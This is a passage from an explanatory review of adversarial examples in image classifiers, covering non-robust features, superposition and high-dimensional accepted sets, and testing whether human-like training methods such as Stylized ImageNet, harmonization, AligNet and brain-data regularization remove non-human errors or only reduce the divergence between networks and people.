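Some adversarial examples carry no useful features at all. Nakkiran built them by searching for an alteration that fools one network but not ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. For a network $f$, the other networks $f_i$, the correct label $y$ and the wrong label $t$, the search minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right].$$

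The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label and the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. The search fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as the usual method. But only 0.8% of its alterations fooled a newly trained network into giving the same wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the usual method. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these alterations, the new network learned the shift, as a person would, because the alterations contained nothing else it could learn. It was right on only 2.5% of ordinary pictures and followed the shift on 75.9%.

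Bugs can appear even when the data contain no fragile features to learn. Nakkiran trained a network to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of them mislabelled. A simple classifier can separate them perfectly even after a change of 0.9 to every pixel value, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But memorising the wrong labels made the network so sensitive that a change of 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. When training stopped before the network had memorised those labels, it was robust.

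Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that fixing all the bugs would leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features, not that adversarial examples can't be bugs. That seems right, but it leaves premise 1 with a practical problem, because someone looking at a single altered picture can't tell whether it comes from a bug or a useful feature.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more networks of the same design and measured how far each successful alteration shifted their average output. A score of 1 means the alteration shifted the output as much as switching between two ordinary pictures with the two labels would, and a score near 0 means it barely shifted the output. The table shows the share of successful alterations that scored below 0.1, most of which are bugs.

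| Largest change to each pixel value | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

In a standard network, the smallest alterations mostly exploit bugs, while slightly larger ones almost always change features that other networks also use. The most startling errors, which come from the smallest changes, are therefore often the least informative. Adversarial training makes both kinds of error rarer, but those that remain at 8/255 are a mixture with a much larger share of bugs. The measure would wrongly count a real feature as a bug if only one of the networks had learned it.

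### High-dimensional geometry

Other researchers trace adversarial examples to the number of pixel values. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that used points on two concentric spheres instead of photographs. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 and sat in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, a network identified the correct sphere for all 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid instead of a sphere, and along most of its axes it passed inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. A search could therefore find misclassified points that random testing had missed.

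This network used roughly the right property, distance from the centre, but gave some directions too much weight and others too little. Its errors show that it learned the rule imprecisely, not that it found some other property that predicts the answer. If most adversarial examples were like this, premise 1 would still be true, but the divergence would come from measuring a familiar feature inaccurately.

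Geometry can't fully explain why networks are fragile on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on the same pictures, so the number of dimensions doesn't make fragility unavoidable. If the number of pixels alone made it unavoidable, people would be fragile too. An inaccurate boundary also doesn't by itself explain why a network trained on altered pictures of birds can learn to recognise real cats.

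### Fragments of familiar features

Even if networks rely on patterns people can't see, those patterns may not be very alien. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish non-robust features that respond to accidental regularities in a dataset from those that respond to small pieces of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A faint trace of whiskers in an alteration may look like noise on its own, although the network learned it from real whiskers. They call such fragments "entangled" with the robust features that people can recognise.

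To test this, they trained networks on relabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the networks should have learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt from a robust network, where only robust features should predict the label. A network that had learned only accidental regularities would do no better than chance. With random labels, accuracy on the small photographs was 21% to 23%, against 10% by chance, but leaked robust features could explain some of that. With shifted labels, which control for the leak, accuracy was only 11% to 14%. On the nine-class photographs, the shifted-label networks scored 22% to 24%, against 11% by chance.

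So at least some non-robust features overlap with robust ones, though the evidence from the small photographs is slight. Where they overlap, the network and the person both use whiskers, but the person needs to see them on a face, while the network may need only a trace that nobody can see. The two still diverge, but much less than if the network were using a statistical regularity with no connection to cats as people know them.

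### Interference between packed features

A network could also have just the features people have and make strange errors because of how it stores them. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and strength $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ from the layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ gives

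$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i).$$

This sum is the interference from the other features, and it is usually small because an ordinary picture activates few features at once. But suppose that "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, and someone raises each of those features by 0.1 (invented figures again). The total interference is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if a dog were fully present, although none of the 100 features has changed much.

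Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with an artificial task. Each input contained separate amounts of evidence for several classes, and a small network had to name the class with the most. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated the most damaging alteration in advance from the overlaps in that layer. The alterations found by an ordinary search closely matched it, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0). Because the task has an exact answer, they could also check that the alterations hadn't changed the correct class.

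This network used only the evidence it was supposed to use, but it still made adversarial errors because of its representation. Premise 1 is still true of this network, since divergence includes differences in representation, but it would be wrong to conclude from the errors that the network was using strange features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the network more robust reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activations into individual features, worked better on more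 robust versions of the network, as less superposition would predict.

They also explain the relabelling experiment by suggesting that the alterations encode interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. If so, the experiment still shows that the alterations contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate set of features that people lack.

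The evidence from realistic networks is weaker than that from toy ones. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image networks with an added narrow layer. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they measured overlap between the final layer's directions for whole classes and didn't recover the features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues also describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

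### The pictures a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approach the difference from the other side. Instead of asking what changes a network's answer, they ask how many different pictures produce the same confident answer. For a class $c$, such as "cat", they define the network's perceptual manifold as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

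where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class. It is simply the set of all possible pictures that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence.

Nobody can list this set, so they sampled it. They started from random noise, repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make "cat" more probable, and stopped when the probability passed 90%. After collecting many such pictures, they calculated how much the pictures varied along each of $D$ perpendicular directions. With $\lambda_j$ for the variance along direction $j$, the participation ratio is

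$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the pictures vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the rest, this equals $k$. If nearly all the variation is along one direction, it is close to 1.

CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values. A standard network's accepted set had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250. A different measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was also much higher for the networks than for the photographs. On full-size photographs, a standard network's accepted set filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, accepted as wide a range of pictures for a string of random letters as for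 "a photo of a bedroom".

A set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to almost every picture. In an ordinary room, a point is usually further from a thin wire than from a large sheet, because the sheet extends in an additional direction and so leaves one fewer in which the point can be away from it. The same happens with thousands of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues model the accepted set as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random, and calculate its average squared distance from a random picture:

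$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2.$$

The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6, and each of the $D-d$ directions that the ellipsoid lacks adds that much to the squared distance. The second term is the squared distance that remains if the ellipsoid, with typical radius $R_{\text{eff}}$, doesn't extend far enough in the directions it has. With 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. Even 50 is more than a typical attack allows, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. But the distances measured for real networks fell almost to zero for the widest sets.

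The same trend appeared across 18 networks, with the more robust ones having accepted sets that had fewer dimensions and were further from random pictures. Most of the sampled pictures looked like noise, even for a network that resisted 43% of attacks. Recognisable animals appeared only in the smallest sets of the most robust networks. In a network that resisted 71% of attacks, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and their samples looked like those animals.

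There are reasons to be careful with the comparison between 3,060 and 10. The search starts from noise, which already varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a slight change to any noise picture is enough, the samples will still be mostly noise and the participation ratio will be high. The short distance may therefore be partly causing the high dimension, as well as resulting from it. The human figure comes from a collection of photographs, so it does not measure what people accept, which would also include drawings, silhouettes and pictures of cats overlaid with static. Robust networks are also usually only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, so a 90% threshold is harder for them to reach than for standard networks.

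Even with those reservations, no person would confidently call the noise pictures cats, so the networks accept many images that people would reject. But we can't tell from this which features lead a network to accept them, because non-robust features, fragments of whiskers or interference could each let noise pass as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause, because robust networks shrink the entire accepted set rather than just ignoring a few features. The two accounts may be more compatible than this argument suggests. If a network stops treating faint patterns as strong evidence, they will no longer make it confident, and it will stop accepting much of the noise.

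### What one error, a pattern and a shared error license

A single non-human error shows that the network's answer to that picture depends on something that doesn't affect people's answers, but not whether the network also uses it on ordinary pictures. Checking whether the error survives small changes to the picture can sometimes help. Crawford and colleagues took altered pictures and applied the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes as in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while about 86% of those built not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct one. If a slight crop removes an error, the error is probably a bug rather than a sign of something the network uses on ordinary pictures.

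If a new network trained on one network's errors learns to label ordinary pictures correctly, the errors contain information useful for the task, and their pattern can support a conclusion about what the first network relies on. How often the errors occur is a poor guide to how far the network diverges from humans. Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose performance changes little when their weights do. With changes of 1/255 to the pictures, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of bugs among the remaining errors fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the network did not use more robust features. The average alteration needed to change the features it shared with other networks stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

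Errors shared across networks are the best evidence that the cause isn't an accident of one training run. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted labels produced with one original network. The designs that learned most from these labels were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if shared errors come from shared features. But networks could also share errors because they store features in similar ways. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the percentage of alterations that also fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. So when several networks make the same non-human error, we can conclude that they have something in common that people lack, but we need to look inside them to find out whether it is a feature or a way of storing features.

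## What human-like training constrains and which errors it removes

Premise 2 is that human-like training makes non-human errors rarer. Most methods of human-like training add a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}.$$

The task term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second term grows as the network differs more from people on whatever measure the engineers chose, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Other methods don't change the loss. They change the training pictures so that a network does well on them only if it uses cues that people use.

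Both approaches constrain only the chosen aspect of the network, and only on the training pictures. A small example shows how much they can leave unconstrained.

### A classifier with three cues

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats using three cues. Cue 1 is the animal's shape, cue 2 is its fur, and cue 3 is a faint pattern that people can't see. Each cue is +1 if it points to a dog and −1 if it points to a cat. The classifier multiplies the cues by weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ and adds the results. Training pushes the total towards +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. People in this example go by shape alone, so their weights are (1, 0, 0).

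On ordinary pictures all three cues agree, and a dog's total is $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$. Any weights that sum to 1 therefore fit perfectly, even (0, 0, 1), which ignores everything people can see. Now the engineers add pictures in which only cue 2 is flipped, such as a dog with a cat's fur, and ask people to label them. People say "dog", so the weights must also satisfy

$$w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

Subtracting this from $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$ gives $2w_2 = 0$, so the classifier has to ignore fur, as people do. But nothing determines how it divides the remaining weight between shape and the faint pattern. Weights of (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) both pass every test so far. If only the faint pattern (cue 3) flips in a picture of a dog, the first classifier's total is still 1, but the second's is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the second answers "cat".

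The extra training can also introduce an error. A classifier with weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) gets the dog with cat's fur wrong, with a total of −0.2, but it is still right when cue 3, the faint pattern, flips, with a total of 0.4. The smallest change to its weights that fits both kinds of training picture gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). This moves some of the weight on fur to the faint pattern, so the classifier now fails when cue 3 flips, with a total of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

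The remaining error can be rare in ordinary use yet easy to find with a targeted search. Ordinary use covers pictures that nobody optimised against the network, including blurred, noisy and unusual ones. A targeted search optimises pictures against the particular network under test. If the faint pattern disagrees with the other cues in one ordinary picture in 10,000, users of the (0.2, 0, 0.8) classifier will hardly ever see it fail, but a search that flips one cue at a time will find the failure within three attempts.

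### Shape against texture

ImageNet, a standard training set for image classifiers, contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained on it often answer differently from people when a picture combines one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that named either the correct shape or the correct texture, while the network ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%.

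To change this, they made Stylized ImageNet by replacing the texture of every photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping the original label. The painting is unrelated to the label, so texture stops being useful, while the object's overall shape mostly survives. They checked this with a network that can only use patches of nine by nine pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on Stylized ImageNet.

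A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also made fewer errors than the standard network on almost every kind of distorted picture tested, including noisy and low-contrast ones, though it had not seen these distortions in training and did worse on blurred pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

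The improvement on distorted pictures may have little to do with shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained networks on edge maps, which are textureless outlines computed from photographs. Of 400 conflict pictures, an ordinary network classified 63 by shape, one trained with stylized pictures 144, and one trained with edge maps 155. Training with stylized pictures reduced errors on distorted photographs, but training with edge maps didn't do so consistently. The best results on distortions came from blending stylized edges with the original photographs, including their textures, and a network trained on these blends relied on shape much less than one trained on stylized edges alone. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles reduced the errors and that the greater use of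 shape was a by-product.

They also took an ordinary network and retrained only the few parameters that rescale its activations. The network then relied on shape considerably more, so it must already have learned shape features but given them little weight. Human-like training can therefore change a network's answers without teaching it new features.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They see limitations in the conflict test and study what networks rely on by suppressing cues in a controlled way. The three-cue example shows one problem with conflict pictures. A classifier that weights shape at 0.45 and texture at 0.55 will choose texture every time they conflict, though it relies on them almost equally. A small shift in the weights would make it choose shape every time. The rise from 22% to 81% could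 therefore exaggerate how much the network's features changed.

### Small alterations

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers in the neighbourhood of each training picture. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right],$$

where $J$ is again the loss and the maximum picks out the most damaging alteration $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Nobody collects any human judgments. People enter only through the assumption that they would give the same label to every picture within $\epsilon$ of the original.

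Adversarial training removes many of the errors it targets. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet networks trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. The networks correctly labelled 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered photographs, and 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, with the same limit on pixel changes. Attacks can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero.

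Reznik and colleagues then searched for errors in a different way. They used controversial stimuli, which are pictures optimised so that two networks give confident and different answers. Their search didn't start from a photograph and stay close to it. Instead, it adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, until one robust network $f_\theta$ was confident of label $A$ and another, $f_\phi$, was confident of label $B$. For a generated picture $x$, it minimised

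$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x).$$

The labels came from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture, choosing between its two labels with no time limit.

On pictures made using a given network, that network's answers matched individual people's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same people's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50%, because the two networks used to make each picture gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of those answers. The scores therefore don't mean the networks were guessing, but they do show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

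A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Many of these disagreements are non-human errors, since people had unlimited time, saw clear pictures and chose between the same two labels. Adversarial training had made the networks robust to small changes to photographs, but a search among generated pictures still found many errors.

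### Where the network looks

Another method, the neural harmonizer, trains a network to respond to the same parts of a picture as people do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human data from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph to help a partner, in this case a network, recognise the object. The parts that players click most often make up a map of what people consider important, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. ClickMe has such maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

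The network's own map comes from its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. With $g(x)$ for the network's map of picture $x$ and $\phi$ for the human map, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert z(P_i(g(x)))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \right\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

Here $P_i$ makes a blurred, smaller copy of each map, so the comparison covers both broad regions and details. The function $z$ puts the two maps on the same scale, and the plus sign discards everything below average, leaving only the important regions. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small and is unrelated to human likeness.

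Before introducing this training, Fel and colleagues compared 84 existing networks with people. They scored each network's maps against the human ones, where 100% meant the network matched people as well as people matched each other. The best score was 38%, and networks more accurate than the one that earned it tended to score lower. The most accurate network, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. Harmonized versions of four networks were both more accurate and more human-like than the ordinary versions, so accuracy and human-like maps don't have to conflict.

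However, two cues can occupy the same pixels. A network that identifies a dog by the shape of its face and one that identifies it by a fine pattern in its facial fur could have very similar maps. Harmonization would discourage both from using the grass in the background, but it wouldn't necessarily make the second network use the shape.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) attacked 283 networks, including harmonized ones, by searching for the smallest alteration to each of 1,000 photographs that changed the network's answer. Harmonization increased the size of the alteration needed. The average straight-line distance between the original and altered photographs was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, which was much less accurate on ordinary photographs. But every attack on every network eventually succeeded. The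 search took only three steps along the same kind of gradient that harmonization reshapes, so part of the increase could come from harmonization making the search harder.

On harmonized networks, the alterations also fell mainly on regions that people consider important, such as a monkey's face, while on other networks, including adversarially trained ones, they affected the background at least as much. Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on important regions are more likely to affect people too. If they do, some of the remaining errors would no longer be non-human. Their evidence is a correlation between the altered regions and the ClickMe maps. Showing people the altered pictures and asking what they see would be a stronger test.

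They also found that more accurate networks tended to need larger alterations to be fooled, even without human-like training. The most accurate network they tested was about as hard to fool as the adversarially trained ones. But the alterations that fooled the more accurate networks matched the human maps less well. A network can therefore become harder to fool while the features behind its errors become less like people's, so researchers should compare any fall in errors after human-like training with results from networks that improved in other ways.

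### Similarity judgments

A label identifies an object but gives little information about how it relates to other objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that a standard vision transformer represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because their texture, colour or background was similar. Their method, AligNet, trains the representation itself.

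The human data come from THINGS, a set of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgment, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, which also shows which two they considered most alike. Fine-tuning networks directly on THINGS almost always made them worse at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that powerful networks quickly overfit to so few pictures and forget earlier skills. AligNet therefore uses the human judgments to build a teacher model, has the teacher judge many more pictures, and trains other networks on those judgments.

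The teacher begins as SigLIP-So400m, a large network that had already learned to match pictures with text. Its weights stay fixed. The researchers train only a linear adjustment to its final representation $x$ of each picture:

$$x' = Wx + b.$$

The similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is the product of their adjusted representations, $S_{ij} = x'_i \cdot x'_j$. For three pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher's probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

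$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

In a made-up example, two dogs have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 with a cake. The cake is then the odd one out with probability $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or about 0.79.

A single person's choice doesn't reveal how close the decision was. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the THINGS answers, which estimates the probability $p^*$ that people would choose each pair. They then chose $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all triplets of

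$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^* \log \frac{p^*}{q},$$

which is zero when the teacher's probabilities equal the human ones. A further penalty keeps $W$ close to a uniform rescaling, so that the teacher doesn't lose the fine distinctions it had already learned. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 66.7%.

Next, the researchers ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and clustered the resulting representations. They repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible pairs. This produced ten million synthetic judgments, which no person checked individually.

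In the last step, called distillation, a student network learns to reproduce these probabilities. If $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $p_S$ is the student's, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_T \log \frac{p_T}{p_S} + \lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert_2^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ is the student's weights and $\theta^*$ is its weights before this training. The second term discourages the student from changing more than it needs to. Unlike in the linear adjustment of the teacher, all the student's weights can change.

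The students became much more like people in how they judge similarity, which is what AligNet trains. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. For triplets of images from three quite different categories, training raised the networks' rate of agreement with the majority of people from between 35% and 57% to between 66% and 69%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others less often, 62% of the time. For triplets within one category, such as three kinds of dog, the gains were smaller, and one network didn't improve at all.

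Errors also became rarer. The clearest gains were on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately. Accuracy rose for every network in the main comparison, by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The students also did better on unfamiliar subtypes, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. On distorted pictures the average gain was 1.8 points, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse. A newer version, SigLIP2, gained little or nothing on these harder ImageNet collections and sometimes lost accuracy.

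Not all of this improvement comes from human judgments. The teacher is a strong network, so students might benefit from imitating it even without the human adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by distilling the original SigLIP network instead, which produced most of the benefit on tasks where a network learns each class from a single example. The human-adjusted teacher added a small but consistent improvement, with higher accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. This control doesn't cover ImageNet-A, so it doesn't show how much of the 9.5 points depended on human judgments.

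The human judgments made a larger difference to the representation. The researchers picked 200 pairs of photographs on which the student networks of the adjusted and unadjusted teachers disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents of each pair were. These ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the similarities from the adjusted teacher's student and −0.12 with those from the unadjusted teacher's student. AligNet therefore does more than suppress embarrassing answers. But the human data affect the teacher only through a linear adjustment based on 1,854 pictures, and the students learn to copy any differences from people that remain in the teacher.

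### Brain recordings

Training on brain recordings seems to bypass behaviour altogether, though the best-known experiment used mice rather than humans. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded thousands of neurons at a time in the visual cortex. Because a neuron's response varies each time the same picture is shown, they trained a small network to predict the responses and used its cleaner predictions in place of the raw recordings.

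For each pair of photographs $i$ and $j$, they calculated how similar the predicted brain responses were, $S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}$, and how similar the image classifier's activations were, $S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}$. The added penalty was

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\right]^2.$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so differences between very high or very low similarities count for more. Training selected which of the classifier's five candidate layers to match, usually one fairly early layer.

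On greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest random noise, the regularized network was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. The gain against adversarial attacks was much smaller. The median change to each pixel value needed to fool the network rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both values are below 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For an adversarially trained network, the median was 0.029. Training on shuffled mouse similarities, which no longer matched the right pictures, raised the median to 0.003, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on how mice see those pictures.

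Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then obtained the same benefits without any brain data. They noticed that the similarities predicted for the mouse brain had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple comparison of pixel values. Using the pixel similarities directly as targets helped against random noise and one kind of attack, but not against adversarial examples transferred from another network. They got better results by simplifying the targets to almost 1 for two pictures with a pixel similarity above 0.8, almost −1 for a similarity below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

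Networks trained with these targets were as robust as the brain-regularized ones to random noise, transferred adversarial examples and an attack that uses only the network's answers. Neither method protected against SimBA, an attack that tries one small change at a time and keeps those that reduce the network's confidence in the correct label. The pixel-based method protected mainly against changes in fine detail and made networks rely more on coarse patterns. The mouse data may have had a similar effect. If so, the network made fewer errors because it relied less on fine detail, and we can't infer from the improvement that it had acquired the features a brain uses.

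### Which errors become rarer

The table compares what these methods constrain with the errors they reduce.

| Training | What it constrains | Errors in ordinary use | Errors found by targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet | Answers when texture is no guide | Fewer on most distortions, more on blur | Little direct evidence |
| Adversarial training | Answers within a set distance of training pictures | Mixed | Far fewer within that distance, but many elsewhere |
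| Harmonization | Which regions affect the answer | Somewhat fewer | Larger alterations needed, but attacks still succeed |
| AligNet | Which pictures have similar representations | Fewer on ImageNet-A, mixed on distortions | Little direct evidence |
| Mouse recordings | Which pictures have similar activations | Fewer under random noise | Slightly larger alterations needed, no protection against SimBA |

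Adversarial training shows most clearly that a network can become harder to attack while making more ordinary errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier survey for a vision transformer trained with and without it. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 11.3% to 8.8%. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on these photographs would therefore favor the one that is far easier to attack. But adversarial training raised accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 32.8% to 50.7%, so its effect on ordinary errors isn't uniformly bad.

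Premise 2 is well supported for the errors each method trains against, but less so for non-human errors in general. Most of these experiments report accuracy, which doesn't separate non-human errors from those people would also make. People do better than networks on ImageNet-A, so many of the errors AligNet removes there are probably non-human. To find out how many, researchers would need to take the network's wrong labels from before and after training and compare them with the labels people give the same pictures.

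A comparison of existing networks gives little reason to expect human-likeness in general to protect against a targeted search for errors. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) scored 118 networks on 106 benchmarks covering similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest limit and had no statistically significant relation at the other two. Average performance on the engineering tasks, which doesn't measure human-likeness as such, explained up to 27%.

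Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy under attack. Some of the strongest predictors measured how often a network chose shape over texture, or how well its activations matched neurons' responses to textures. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the two stronger attacks, so networks that behaved more like people on those tests were often easier to fool. These are correlations among networks that differ in many other ways, so they don't show the effect of training a network to score higher on a particular benchmark. But they do mean that a good average score for human-likeness is weak evidence that a targeted search for inputs that fool the network will fail.

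## Whether the difference remains when the errors are gone

Premise 3 is that human-like training reduces non-human errors more than it reduces the divergence between networks and people. To test it, researchers have to measure the divergence without relying on the errors that the training removed. Most have used model metamers, which show what a network ignores, or controversial stimuli, which show where one network's categories differ from another's and from people's.

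### How a metamer reveals what a network ignores

To make a metamer, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with a natural picture $x$, such as a photograph of a dog, and recorded the activations $a(x)$ it produced in one layer of a network. They then took a picture of random noise, $x'$, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

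$$\frac{\lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert}{\lVert a(x) \rVert}.$$

The network's weights stay fixed. The formula does not reward $x'$ for looking like a dog, so $x'$ will look like one only as far as the activations require.

Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so two pictures that produce the same activations in one layer also produce the same activations in every later layer and get the same label. In practice the match is approximate. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations were much closer to the original's than chance would explain.

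The three-cue classifier from the previous section shows how a network can miss a change that matters to people. With weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8) on shape, fur and a faint pattern, an ordinary dog scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Suppose the cues can take any value, and someone lowers the shape cue from 1 to 0 while raising the faint pattern from 1 to 1.25. The score is still 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the classifier can't distinguish the new picture from the original, even though the dog's shape is gone.

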